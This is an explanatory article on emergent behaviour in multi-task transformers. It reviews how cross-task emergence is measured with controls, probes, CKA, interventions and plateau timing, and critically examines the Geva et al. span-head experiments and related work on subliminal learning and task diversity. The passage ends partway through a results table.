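# Emergent behaviour in multi-task transformers and what it means for interpreting shared representations

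## What multi-task training is and how behaviour absent from single-task training is measured

Multi-task training means training one neural network on several tasks together, with most or all of its weights used for every task. A network trained this way sometimes does things that it does not do when trained on only one of the tasks. For example, it may learn a task that it could not learn when trained on that task alone, or one part of it may give sensible answers to questions that part was not trained to answer. This matters to people who study the numbers inside a network to find out what it is computing, because those numbers may depend on which other tasks were included in training.

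Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence, usually text cut into short pieces called tokens, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The values the network computes for a given input are its activations. Its weights, or parameters, are the same for every input. Training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples.

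### One network, several tasks

There are two common ways to train one transformer on several tasks. One is to give each task an output head, a small network on top of the shared one that produces the answer for that task or answer format. *What's in Your Head?* (Geva, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes the shared model as turning an input x into activations H, one vector per token, and each head as turning H into a probability for every answer y it can give. A fixed rule or a small classifier picks which head's answer to use, and the system discards the other heads' outputs. Heads are often small, sometimes a single linear layer, so the shared model has to do nearly all the computation. H is a shared representation to the extent that more than one task uses it.

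Alternatively, the model can have a single output, normally text, with the task indicated in the input. The input may name the task ("translate into German:") or imply it, as a question implies that an answer should follow. All tasks then share every weight, and only the input distinguishes them. The model has no spare output heads to examine, which rules out one of the measurements below.

Multi-task training predates transformers. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared small networks with one output each against a single network with one output per task and a shared hidden layer (the layer between input and output). In a simulated driving problem, the main task was to predict the steering direction from a strip of road image 32 pixels wide, and the eight extra tasks included locating the road's edges. Joint training cut the steering error by 15.9% relative to the best single-task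 network size, and by 27.7% relative to the single-task average. The joint network was trained on the same images, with more labels for each.

Part of Caruana's explanation is a mechanism he called eavesdropping. Suppose two tasks both benefit from a feature of the input that is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from the other. A network trained only on the harder task may never learn the feature. If the network trains on both, training on the easier task builds the feature into the hidden layer, and the harder task's output need only connect to it. Caruana concluded that joint training allows features to develop that would not have developed in any network trained on the tasks in isolation. This is an example of cross-task emergence, meaning behaviour or internal structure that appears after joint training and is absent, or much weaker, in networks trained on one task at a time.

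A network trained on several tasks may share only part of its representation between them. Caruana trained one network on 120 small if-then-else functions and checked how strongly each of its 64 hidden units affected each output. Functions relied more on the same units when they had more variables in common, and tended to use different units when they had none in common, even though every output could use all 64.

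Training tasks together can also make one of them worse, an effect called negative transfer. Caruana's results include mild cases. A network that predicted a robot's sensor readings at several distances ahead had 10.9% less error than a separate network at 8 metres but 2.7% more at 1 metre, though the increase was not statistically significant. In a model of pneumonia risk, adding an output with a different error measure reduced mistakes in identifying the safest 10 to 30% of patients but slightly increased them for the safest 40 and 50%. Caruana thought there might never be a theory that reliably predicts which tasks help each other, and advised testing multi-task training on each problem.

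### Three meanings of "emergent"

Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" for at least three different comparisons, which causes a lot of confusion. One is between the same network trained on a single task and trained on several. Another is between model sizes, where an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones, though it is disputed whether such jumps are as sharp as they look. A third is between points in a single training run, where an ability is missing at one step and present thousands of steps later.

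A made-up example can show all three senses. Sorting emerges across tasks if a network with a million weights never learns to sort lists when trained only on sorting, but does learn when also trained to find the largest item. If a network with ten million weights learns to sort when trained on sorting alone, sorting also emerges with model size. If the larger network's error stays flat for 20,000 steps and then drops sharply, sorting emerges during training too. None of these facts implies the others. From here on, "emergent" means emergent across tasks unless stated otherwise.

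### The single-task control

Since the definition is a comparison, every claim of cross-task emergence is only as reliable as its single-task control, which is the same network trained on one of the tasks alone. The control must have the same data, number of training steps and starting weights, and each of these is easy to get wrong.

Data is the hardest factor to match between a joint model and its single-task control. Caruana's extra tasks were extra labels on inputs that the control was also trained on. In language work, a second task nearly always brings its own texts, so the joint model also trains on more text. Geva and colleagues' main control, for example, removed both a head and the questions that head answered, so it did not separate the two changes. A good remedy is Caruana's shuffle test, which keeps the extra task but reassigns its labels at random among the training examples.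 The network still has the additional outputs and the same distribution of labels, but the labels no longer carry information about the inputs. On all three of his main problems, shuffling brought the joint network back to roughly single-task performance. This rules out several mundane explanations, such as that extra outputs act as helpful noise or raise the effective learning rate of the early weights. It does not fully rule out that extra tasks help by using up surplus capacity, so Caruana also compared the joint network with single-task networks of many sizes.

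The right length for a single-task control run depends on what it is meant to match. If a joint run of 10,000 steps divides its examples equally between two tasks, each task gets 5,000 steps' worth. A 5,000-step control matches the examples seen of that task, and a 10,000-step control matches total computation. An effect that appears against both controls is much more convincing than one that appears against only one. Tasks also reach their best performance at different times, so stopping a joint run at one common step can make joint training look harmful when the poor result comes from the stopping rule.

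Experiments comparing single-task and multi-task training should use several random starts per condition, and the same starts in both, because the starting weights affect which solution a network reaches. Caruana built one task with two good solutions, A and B, and a second task with solutions A and C. Networks trained only on the first task were equally likely to reach A or B, but networks trained on both tasks usually reached A, the shared solution. An experimenter with a single run per condition could easily have missed this effect, or seen it where it did not exist, since half of the single-task networks reach A anyway. When Caruana gave the first task a strong preference for B, the second task usually ended in C, which shows that joint training can push representations apart as well as together. For a pre-trained language model, both conditions should begin from the same pre-trained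 weights, because otherwise the earlier training may have produced the effect.

Even a perfect control shows only that joint training caused the behaviour under one set of conditions. It does not show how, or rule out that the single-task network could develop the same behaviour with more data or training time.

### Reading activations through another head, or through a probe

A simple experiment on a model with several heads is to give it an input from one task and examine the output of another task's head. The head whose output the system uses for that input is the target head, and the other, whose output is normally discarded, is the steered head. If the shared network produced unrelated activations for each task, the steered head would receive activations unlike any in its training, and its output should be arbitrary. Geva and colleagues report that, for several pairs of heads, the steered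 head's output is meaningfully related to the target task. This is evidence that the activations hold relevant information in a form the steered head's existing weights can use.

The advantage of this method is that it fits no parameters to the question under study. Its drawback is that a head can produce only a few kinds of output. A head that can only copy spans of its input will sometimes copy a relevant one by chance, or because it tends to select names and numbers. The base rate is how often the same head does this after single-task training. Even if the steered head's output looks good, it does not establish that the target head uses the same information.

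Linear probes work on any network, with or without heads. The experimenter records the network's activations for many inputs, fits a linear model to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, and tests the model on new inputs. High accuracy means that the property can be computed from a weighted sum of the activations.

A probe may learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, the text model BERT-base has activations with 768 units, and a linear probe on them can fit any labelling of 768 examples, even a random one, if their activation vectors are linearly independent. Accuracy on the probe's own training data is therefore very weak evidence. Held-out accuracy is better evidence, but a probe can still work out the answer from simpler properties of the input, such as which words occur, that an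 untrained network would also pass along. Researchers usually check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network and by training it on shuffled labels. For cross-task questions, the single-task control serves much of the same purpose, because an identical probe trained on identical data could have learned the answer itself in either network. A difference in probe accuracy then shows that joint training made the quantity easier to read linearly, though the control may hold the same information in a form that is harder to read linearly. As with steered heads, the difference does not show whether the network uses the information.

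### Comparing two networks with CKA

A probe tests for one quantity at a time. To measure how similar two networks' representations are overall, researchers need a score that compares whole sets of activations. They can't match the networks unit by unit, because unit 5 in one has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, instead compared relations between inputs. Their method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then compares the two networks' tables of similarities to give a score from 0 to 1.

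For the common linear version, let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other network's activations for the same inputs. Centre both by subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ · ‖Y′Y‖)

where the prime swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

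Linear CKA can be worked out by hand for two networks with one unit each and three inputs. Let X = (−1, 0, 1) and Y = (−2, 0, 2) be the units' activations. Y′X is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which squares to 16. X′X is 2 and Y′Y is 8, and their product is also 16. CKA is the ratio of these two numbers, so it is 1, because the second network only doubles the scale. Now let Y = (1, −2, 1). Y′X is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. The terms cancel because X gives the first and third inputs opposite values, while Y gives them the same value. But this second Y is exactly 3X² − 2, so X fully determines Y even though their linear CKA is 0, which means that a score of 0 does not show that two representations are unrelated.

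CKA stays the same when the activation space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that any score unaffected by all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as inputs, so such a score is useless for wide layers.

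### Where CKA misleads

CKA's best-documented weakness is that it gives high scores to unrelated data when there are many units and few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two random matrices, which reduces to P / (P + N + 1) when both have P units and N inputs. Two unrelated sets of 768 random units would score about 0.88 on 100 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000. Real activations spread over fewer directions than random ones, so these figures illustrate the bias but can't be used to correct real scores. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, shuffling which image went with which recording left ordinary CKA unchanged. A debiased version correctly gave zero for the shuffled data.

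Debiasing is worth doing, but it isn't a complete cure. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all, and propose a related distance that does have one. (The debiased version corrects the terms of the fraction, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not in general unbiased.)

Searching for the best match makes the inflation worse. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs of layers, and the highest of 144 scores will look good even if none of them reflects a real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems. They shuffle the inputs of one network many times, recompute the score the study reports (including any maximum over layers), and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. In their analysis, much of the published evidence that large networks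 converge on one global geometry disappears, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remains. Each comparison between a joint model and its single-task control needs its own shuffled baseline, even though the two usually have the same width, because chance CKA depends on how many directions the activations occupy, and a second task may well change that.

CKA can also be low for representations that are alike in every way that matters to the task. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved a subset of the points away from the rest, in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and the altered copy fell to about 0, while one linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of tens of thousands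 of points far enough had a similar effect. They also retrained a network to maximise CKA between all its layers, and then to minimise it. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% and 85.4% respectively. Davari and colleagues note that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications.

Multi-task training plausibly produces the kind of change that Davari and colleagues made by hand. Separating two tasks' inputs can help a network perform both, and an easy way to separate them is to shift the representations of all of one task's inputs in a common direction. If someone compares two networks by computing CKA over a mixture of both tasks' inputs, a large shift in only one network will lower the score and a large shift in both will raise it, regardless of how similar the networks are within each task. It is safer to compute the score separately on each task's inputs and to report which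 inputs were used. The choice of inputs matters even without such a shift. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that the error from sampling units or inputs evenly shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a skewed sample converges on the score of a differently weighted representation.

CKA depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, which is perhaps its most serious weakness for an interpreter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. The change in CKA exceeded the ordinary difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance,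 which rotates one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, passed the equivalent threshold after 85% of the directions had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. So if joint training adds a small, low-variance feature that one task depends on completely, CKA can remain near 1.

High CKA isn't evidence of learning either. Davari and colleagues found fairly high scores between the early layers of a trained image network, a network trained on random labels, and an untrained network, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike.

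### Interventions

Unlike the measurements so far, an intervention tests what the network does with its activations. The experimenter changes an activation, lets the rest of the computation run, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, if a certain vector holds the number 7 for use in a sum, replacing it with the vector for a 9 should raise the answer by 2. This is a much stronger test than seeing whether the answer changes at all, since damage to almost any part of a network changes something. For comparison, the experimenter also needs to make a change of the same size somewhere that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis. Geva and colleagues, for instance, swapped the vectors of digits that the steered head had selected and, as a baseline, those of digits it had not selected.

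If changing an activation changes the output as predicted, the output depends on that activation for those inputs. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in a second place, so that changing one copy has no effect. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the response may then be weak evidence of how the network ordinarily works. To support a claim about cross-task emergence, researchers have to repeat the intervention in the single-task control, because a mechanism found in both networks is not an effect of joint training.

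### Loss plateaus and learning transitions

The last two measurements concern learning itself. On some tasks the loss barely moves for a long stretch, called a loss plateau, and then falls quickly. To test whether a second task helps, researchers can train with and without it and compare the number of steps before the fall. The result depends on the learning rate and on the threshold that defines "leaving" the plateau. Plateau lengths can also vary a lot between random starts, so a few runs per condition are weak evidence. As discussed earlier, it matters whether steps are counted in total or per task. If four tasks share the training equally and one leaves its plateau at step 10,000, the model has had 2,500 steps' worth of that task's examples. If the task leaves its plateau at step 8,000 when trained alone, joint training took more total steps but less than a third as many examples of the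 task.

If a single-task control is still on its plateau when the run ends, the result gives only a lower bound on the training time needed to learn the task. A model that hasn't learned the task in 50,000 steps might still learn it with more training.

The learning transition is measured in model size rather than training time, as the size of the smallest model that learns a task. Finding it requires training models of increasing size, both on the task alone and jointly with other tasks, and noting where each series first succeeds. If a task needs 100,000 weights alone and 30,000 alongside other tasks, joint training has lowered the transition. Although the unit is model size, the effect still comes from changing which tasks are trained together. The measurement is no more precise than the spacing between the sizes tested. It also depends on the length of training, because a small model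 still on a plateau when training ends counts as too small, even though it might have learned the task in a longer run. Unless the small models get long runs, an apparent shift in the transition may only reflect a shorter plateau.

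## Language models with several output heads: what the unused head says

When a model with several heads answers a question, only one head's output is used. Geva and colleagues believed they were the first to analyse the output of the unused heads in transformers. In each of three models built on BERT-base, they checked whether the output of an unused head (the "steered head") was related to the answer from the head in use (the "target head"). They chose pairs in which the steered head could in principle express an explanation of the answer, so we can't infer from their results how often two arbitrary heads interact.

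### How one task can reach another task's head

All three models use one shared transformer to turn an input x into activations H. The probability of an answer y is then a sum over the heads:

p(y | x) = Σₒ p(o | x) · p(y | H, ψₒ)

Here o runs over the heads, ψₒ are the weights of head o, and p(o | x) is the probability that the model picks head o for input x. Training increases the sum for the correct answer, and a head that cannot produce that answer contributes zero.

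Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic question is 72,024, which does not appear in the passage. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to the head that generates numbers and 0.1 to the head that copies spans, which are stretches of the input text. If the number head gives 72,024 a probability of 0.5, the total probability of the correct answer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The training step raises this probability by adjusting the number head, the part that chooses between heads, and the shared transformer. It does not change the span head's own weights, because no change to them would let the head copy a number that isn't in the text. Such questions can therefore affect the span head only through the shared transformer.

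### Finding the numbers in a sum

The first model answers questions from DROP, a dataset of short passages with questions that often need arithmetic. Its span head is a single linear layer that labels each token as beginning a span, inside a span, or outside any span. This design comes from *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) and lets the head select several spans at once. The model's generative head is a transformer decoder that writes a number digit by digit while attending to H.

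One DROP passage lists the populations of towns in Moldova, and the question asks how many people live in Cahul, Soroca and Orhei combined. The passage contains 15 numbers, counting a year and two percentages, and the answer is the sum of three of them (28,763 + 22,196 + 21,065 = 72,024). The generative head has to produce this total. The span head can't, but it could select the three numbers being added, which Geva and colleagues call the arguments.

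To test this, they had crowdworkers mark the arguments for 400 questions whose answers were numbers absent from the passage, and the average was 1.95 arguments per question. Recall is the share of marked arguments that the span head selected, and precision is the share of its selections that were marked arguments. For example, if the marked arguments were the figures for Cahul, Soroca and Orhei, and the head selected those for Cahul, Soroca and Ungheni (32,828), recall and precision would both be two thirds.

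The jointly trained span head had a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.60. The control, which had no generative head and trained only on questions with span answers, had a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.32. The joint model found every argument in 41% of the questions, and the control did so in 10%. On ordinary span questions, the control had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 64.3 and the joint model 63.0, so the gap was not simply due to the control being worse at extracting spans.

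Part of the recall gap comes from how many spans each head selects. The control selected 1.0 spans per question and the joint model 2.1, and a head that selects one number can find at most half the numbers in a two-number sum. Selecting more spans would normally lower precision, but here precision nearly doubled. Multiplying spans by precision gives roughly 0.3 correct numbers per question for the control and 1.3 for the joint model. The larger number of spans and the higher precision contribute about equally to that fourfold increase.

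The increase in the number of spans is odd because the span head trained on DROP, where fewer than 5% of examples have more than one span as their answer. The head also selected several spans more often than the control did on arithmetic word problems from outside DROP. On the DROP questions, it tended to select slightly too many spans. For one question with the arguments 1923 and 1922, it returned 1923, 1937 and 1922.

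Geva and colleagues also report that the model's answers were better on questions where the span head found more of the arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.35. They call this high, but it is moderate at best. It also adds little evidence, because we would expect the same correlation if some questions were easier for both heads.

### What the DROP control started from

The model learned arithmetic from synthetic data, not from DROP. It started from GenBERT, a version of BERT that Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) had already trained on a million synthetic calculations and 2.5 million synthetic questions about short generated passages, as described in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*. This training raised the same architecture's F1 score on DROP from 49.3 to 72.3.

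This matters because the synthetic stage was multi-task training, with a decoder and span heads learning together on number problems. In one type of problem, the model must find the largest of several numbers, such as 13.42, 115.5 and 72.76. Since the answer appears in the input, the loss trains the span heads to select it and the decoder to write it out. The new model kept the encoder but not the span heads it had been trained with. The generated passages also closely resembled those in DROP. According to *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021), they covered the same two topics (American football and history) with similar vocabulary, the same operations and similar ranges of numbers.

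The 2021 paper doesn't make clear whether the control also started from GenBERT. According to its appendix, all variants of the joint model, MseGenBERT, started from the fully prepared GenBERT checkpoint. The control appears as MseBERT in the main results, which suggests that it started from plain BERT. But a later appendix describes what seems to be the same control as MseGenBERT with only the span head, which suggests that it started from the GenBERT checkpoint.

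The scores on span questions weakly suggest that the control was built on the checkpoint rather than on plain BERT. In the 2020 experiments, synthetic training raised F1 on single-span answers from 67.3 to 74.5, so a control built on plain BERT should trail the joint model on span questions by several points. Instead, it leads by 1.3. However, the control trained only on span questions, which could have made up the difference.

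The comparison is confounded whichever model the control started from. If it started from plain BERT, it lacked 3.5 million synthetic examples as well as the generative head and DROP's number questions, so an unknown part of the gap between 0.20 and 0.56 comes from the synthetic examples. The effect would still come from multi-task training, but perhaps mostly from an earlier round of it. If the control started from GenBERT, it isn't really a single-task network, because its weights had already been jointly trained on arithmetic. The gap would then measure the effect of stopping joint training, and a true single-task control might score below 0.20.

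Four models would test this: plain BERT and GenBERT, each fine-tuned once on all of DROP and once on span questions alone. These models are small, so the experiment would take little compute. But the span-only models would never have trained on a question like the one about Cahul, so some of their poor performance might just come from unfamiliarity. A joint model trained on number questions with shuffled answers, as in Caruana's test, would help show how much.

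### Swapping digits

To test whether the generative head uses the vectors that the span head picks out, Geva and colleagues edited those vectors as the generative head read them.

The edit relies on how attention works. Each token supplies a key, which determines how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the vector that gets passed on. The decoder normally takes both from H. GenBERT also splits numbers into single digits, so every digit has a vector of its own. The procedure for a question with a numerical answer is:

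1. Find the digit to which the span head gives the highest probability of beginning a span.
2. Pick another digit in the input at random.
3. Swap the values of these two digits in the decoder's attention and leave their keys in place. The decoder then attends to the same positions as before but receives the wrong digit's vector at each of the two.
4. Generate the answer again and compare it with the original.

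In the population example, the first digit might be the 2 in 28,763 and the random one the 5 in Chisinau's 590,631. If the decoder still adds the same three numbers but reads 28,763 as 58,763, its answer should go from 72,024 to 102,024. This change of 30,000 is the difference between the two digits multiplied by a power of ten. Changes of this form counted as predictable. The baseline was to swap the two digits that the span head rated most likely to lie outside any span.

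The experiment used 6,051 questions. Swapping the span head's top digit changed the answer in 40.6% of them, while the baseline swap changed it in only two (0.03%). Of the 2,460 changed answers, 543 (22.1%) were predictable, compared with a reported 10% for random guessing. The model's original answer was right in 76% of the predictable cases and 69% of the others.

The contrast between 40.6% and 0.03% is good evidence that the span head separates digits that affect the generative head's answers from digits that don't. But the contrast overstates how precisely the span head does this, because the baseline swaps the two digits at the opposite extreme. Swapping two random digits would be a more informative comparison. A random digit will sometimes belong to an argument, especially in a passage with few numbers, so a random swap would presumably change many more than two answers.

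The result for predictable changes is much weaker. They made up 22.1% of changed answers and 9% of all the questions tested. The chance level is also uncertain. Small differences between digits are more common than large ones, so two unrelated pairs of unequal digits have the same difference about 14% of the time. That is the right baseline if a swap alters exactly one digit of the answer at random, but the baseline is lower if swaps often scramble several digits. Pairing each changed answer with the digits swapped in a different question would measure the baseline directly. The 22.1% rate is probably above chance on any of these assumptions, which supports the claim that the model sometimes carries out the same calculation with one digit replaced, but doesn't show that it usually does.

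Geva and colleagues write that the extracted spans affect the generated answer, but more precisely, the vectors at those positions affect it. The generative head never receives the span head's output, so deleting the span head after training would not change the generated answer. The span head is useful here for locating vectors that the generative head depends on.

The swap test also doesn't show that joint training created this link, because nobody ran it with a single-task control. The control has no generative head to disturb, but its span head could choose which digits to swap in the joint model. If those swaps also changed nearly 40% of the answers, much of the apparent connection between the heads would be a general tendency of span heads to select prominent numbers.

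### Supporting sentences for yes-or-no answers

The second model has a classification head in place of the generative one. It answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one place in the text. The classification head decides whether the answer is yes, no, a span of the text, or missing. If it chooses a span, the span head supplies one. The questions of interest are the yes-or-no ones, for which the model does not use the span head's output.

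HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer. Geva and colleagues took the span head's five most probable spans and counted a supporting sentence as covered if any of the five fell inside it. One question asks whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. Two of the top five spans contained the buildings' heights, 749 feet and 628 feet respectively, so a reader could use them to check the model's answer. But another span was just the word "building", which would also have counted as covering its sentence, because the scoring rule excludes only single very common words such as "the".

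The joint model covered all the supporting sentences in 60.5% of the yes-or-no questions. The control, which trained only the span head and never trained on a yes-or-no question, did so in 53.9%. The paper reports this gap of 6.6 percentage points as a 10.9% increase, which is relative to the joint model's score. Relative to the control's score, the usual baseline, the increase is 12.2%. A second measure, based on how far down the list the first irrelevant span appears, was 0.867 for the joint model and 0.828 for the control.

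The control reaches nearly 90% of the joint model's score, so most of this behaviour doesn't depend on joint training. This isn't surprising, because a head trained to find answers will tend to select names and facts connected to the question, and in a comparison of two buildings those are in the supporting sentences. The task was also fairly easy, because the models received only the paragraphs that contained the evidence. The paper reports no score for random spans, so it is hard to say how much of the 53.9% reflects skill.

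This control is, however, closer to the joint model than the DROP control is. Yes-or-no questions are a small fraction of HotpotQA, so the two models trained on almost the same data, and no synthetic arithmetic training complicates the comparison. The main worry is noise, because the paper reports only one score per model, with no spread over random starts. Sampling error adds to this. With 500 test questions, for example, it alone would give each score a margin of about 4 points either way. The 6.6-point gap might well be real, but the experiment needs repeating to confirm it.

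### A summariser that responds to the question

In the first two models, both heads trained on the same dataset. The third model combines HotpotQA with CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles and summaries. Its summarisation head scores every sentence and returns the top three. Training alternated between a batch of questions and a batch of articles, so the summarisation head never trained on an input that contained a question.

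Geva and colleagues then gave it HotpotQA inputs and measured what share of the supporting sentences appeared among its three choices:

| Method | Supporting sentences found |
|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.79 |
| Control trained only on summarisation | 0.69 |
| Joint model with the question masked | 0.66 |
| First three sentences | 0.60 |
| Three random sentences | 0.53 |

The random baseline is high because the passages are short. The joint model scores 0.26 above it and the control 0.16 above it, so ordinary summarisation training already gives about 60% of the joint model's improvement over chance. This may be because important sentences in a passage are often relevant to a question about it.

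Masking the question lowered the joint model's score by 0.13, leaving it slightly below the control. This counts against the explanation that the joint model does better only because it has trained on HotpotQA passages and the control has not, since masking the question doesn't remove that familiarity with the passages. The summarisation head's choices therefore depend on the question, even though its own training never involved one.

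Some further support for this comes from the summarisation head, which scores the question as if it were another sentence of the text. The joint model's head ranked the question significantly higher than the control's did, even though the joint model was slightly worse at summarising the news articles. It scored 42.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, against the control's 43.6.

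The control's score with the question masked is missing. If it also fell by 0.13, both heads would depend equally on the question, and joint training would have contributed something other than this dependence. Both heads might, for example, give higher scores to sentences that share words with the question. The difference in how the two models rank the question makes equal dependence unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Masking also produces an input unlike anything in training, which could lower the score by itself.

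A plausible explanation is that the question-answering heads rely on H to encode which sentences are relevant to the question, and the summarisation head uses that information as a measure of importance. Geva and colleagues did not examine H for this information, and they ran the swap test only on the DROP model.

### Why less sharing weakens the effect

If the steered head's behaviour comes from the shared transformer, then giving the heads more weights of their own should reduce it. Geva and colleagues tested this on DROP by giving the span head two or four layers instead of one. In a separate model, they gave the decoder its own weights instead of the ones it shares with the encoder in the original model.

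| Model | Recall | Precision | All arguments found | Spans per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, original | 0.56 | 0.60 | 41% | 2.1 |
| Joint, two-layer span head | 0.48 | 0.72 | 26% | 1.2 |
| Joint, four-layer span head | 0.47 | 0.71 | 24% | 1.2 |
| Joint, separate decoder weights | 0.48 | 0.69 | 27% | 1.2 |
| Span-only control | 0.20 | 0.32 | 10% | 1.0 |

All three changes had nearly the same result. The head went back to selecting about one span per question, as in its training data. It found all the arguments much less often, but the spans it selected were right more often than before. The changes weakened its tendency to select several numbers, but it still tended to select relevant ones, and its recall stayed at more than twice the control's level.

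This behaviour makes sense for a deeper head. A one-layer head scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations. If the generative head's training makes arguments resemble answers along the directions that this sum uses, the arguments get similar scores to answers. A deeper head can learn a conditional rule, for instance to select a relevant token only if the question asks for a span. This rule fits the head's own training questions equally well, and it would suppress extra selections on arithmetic questions.

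The decoder needs a different explanation, because separating its weights leaves the span head unchanged. When the weights are shared, a training step that trains the decoder to attend to the numbers in a sum also changes how the encoder's tokens attend to one another. Separate weights prevent this, but the decoder still reads H and so still influences how the encoder builds it. The paper's evidence is consistent with both explanations but doesn't test either.

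This is the best-controlled comparison in the DROP experiments. All four joint models are variants of MseGenBERT, so according to the paper's appendix they started from the same checkpoint, and they trained on the same questions. They also answered about equally well, with overall F1 between 70.4 and 71.0. Each figure again comes from a single model, but three different changes with effects in the same direction are more convincing than one. In the HotpotQA model, adding a second layer to each head lowered the share of fully covered questions from 60.5% to 56.8%. This drop is more than half of the model's advantage over the control, but it is small enough to be noise.

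The result also poses a practical problem for using a spare head as an explanation. A design choice that barely affected the model's accuracy changed how much of a calculation the span head displayed. Two models could answer equally well, and perhaps in the same way, while the span head displayed two arguments in one model and only one in the other.

### Later work

No replication or direct follow-up of the study was known as of October 2026, though one may exist. The evidence therefore still comes from three fine-tuned models of BERT-base size from 2021. Language models are now far larger and mostly produce all their answers through a single text output, so the experiment would need some adaptation to run on them.

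The most closely related later work is on subliminal learning, in which one network picks up a skill by imitating another network's outputs that seem unrelated to the skill. In the simplest version, a teacher network learns to classify images of handwritten digits, and has a few spare outputs that play no part in its training. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, three spare outputs were enough for the student to classify over half of the real test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

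Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how this can happen. Let g(x) be the activations of the last shared layer. The ten class scores are z = W_z g(x) and the spare outputs are h = W_h g(x), so the two sets of outputs have only g in common. Suppose the teacher takes one training step on a digit and the student takes one step towards the teacher's spare outputs on a noise image. The student's class scores for the digit then change by approximately

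Δz ≈ −c · M Mᵀ ∇ℓ, where M = W_z K W_hᵀ

Here c is a positive constant and ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the class scores would increase the teacher's loss. The matrix K measures how far a change in the shared weights moves g for the digit and the noise image together. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of the form M Mᵀ never produces a vector whose dot product with the original is negative. So, to this approximation, imitating the spare outputs either reduces the student's loss on the digit or leaves it unchanged.

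The derivation requires the same M to appear twice, which happens only because the teacher and student have the same starting weights. Experiments reported by Li and colleagues also support the need for shared starting weights. M has only one column per spare output, which limits how much a few spare outputs can pass on. The exact guarantee holds only for single steps. Other terms appear over a full training run, although Li and colleagues argue that a component of the same form persists.

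This supports the general idea behind the span-head experiments, that an output can carry information about a task it never trained on because both use the same layers. It is still far from a replication, because the networks are small image classifiers and a second network has to extract the information. A person cannot interpret the raw values of an untrained output, whereas the DROP span head's output is readable because that head had separately learned to select meaningful pieces of text.

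## Small transformers that learn a task only, or sooner, alongside others

In the span-head experiments, it was hard to separate the effect of joint training from differences in the models' earlier training and data. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by training small networks from random weights on program-generated tasks, where they control how many examples of each task a network receives. Several groups have found that such networks learn some tasks much sooner, or with far fewer weights, when they train on other tasks at the same time. In some cases, the single-task control had still not learned the task when the experiment ended.

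### Six tasks in one batch

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained 12-layer transformers to work out a hidden function from examples. Each training sequence contains 120 inputs, each followed by the function's value for that input, and the model has to predict each value from the pairs before it. The function changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the sequence itself. This is in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights.

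In the linear regression task, each input is a list of ten random numbers, and the function is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights. Quadratic regression uses products of pairs of inputs, sparse linear regression uses only three of the ten numbers, and LeakyReLU regression halves the weighted sum whenever it is negative. The two parity tasks use inputs of ten values, each 1 or −1. Sparse Parity(2) multiplies two of the ten values, and the model has to work out which of the 45 possible pairs is used. Sparse Parity(3) multiplies three values.

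Each training step used 64 sequences in total, so a single-task model trained on 64 sequences of its task per step, while a model with six tasks trained on about 11 of each. Kim and colleagues scaled each task's loss to stay near 1 on the plateau, and counted the plateau as over once the average loss across 100 steps fell below 0.8. The table gives the average time to reach that point, in thousands of steps.

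| Tasks trained together | Sparse Parity(2) | Sparse Parity(3) | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | LeakyReLU regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
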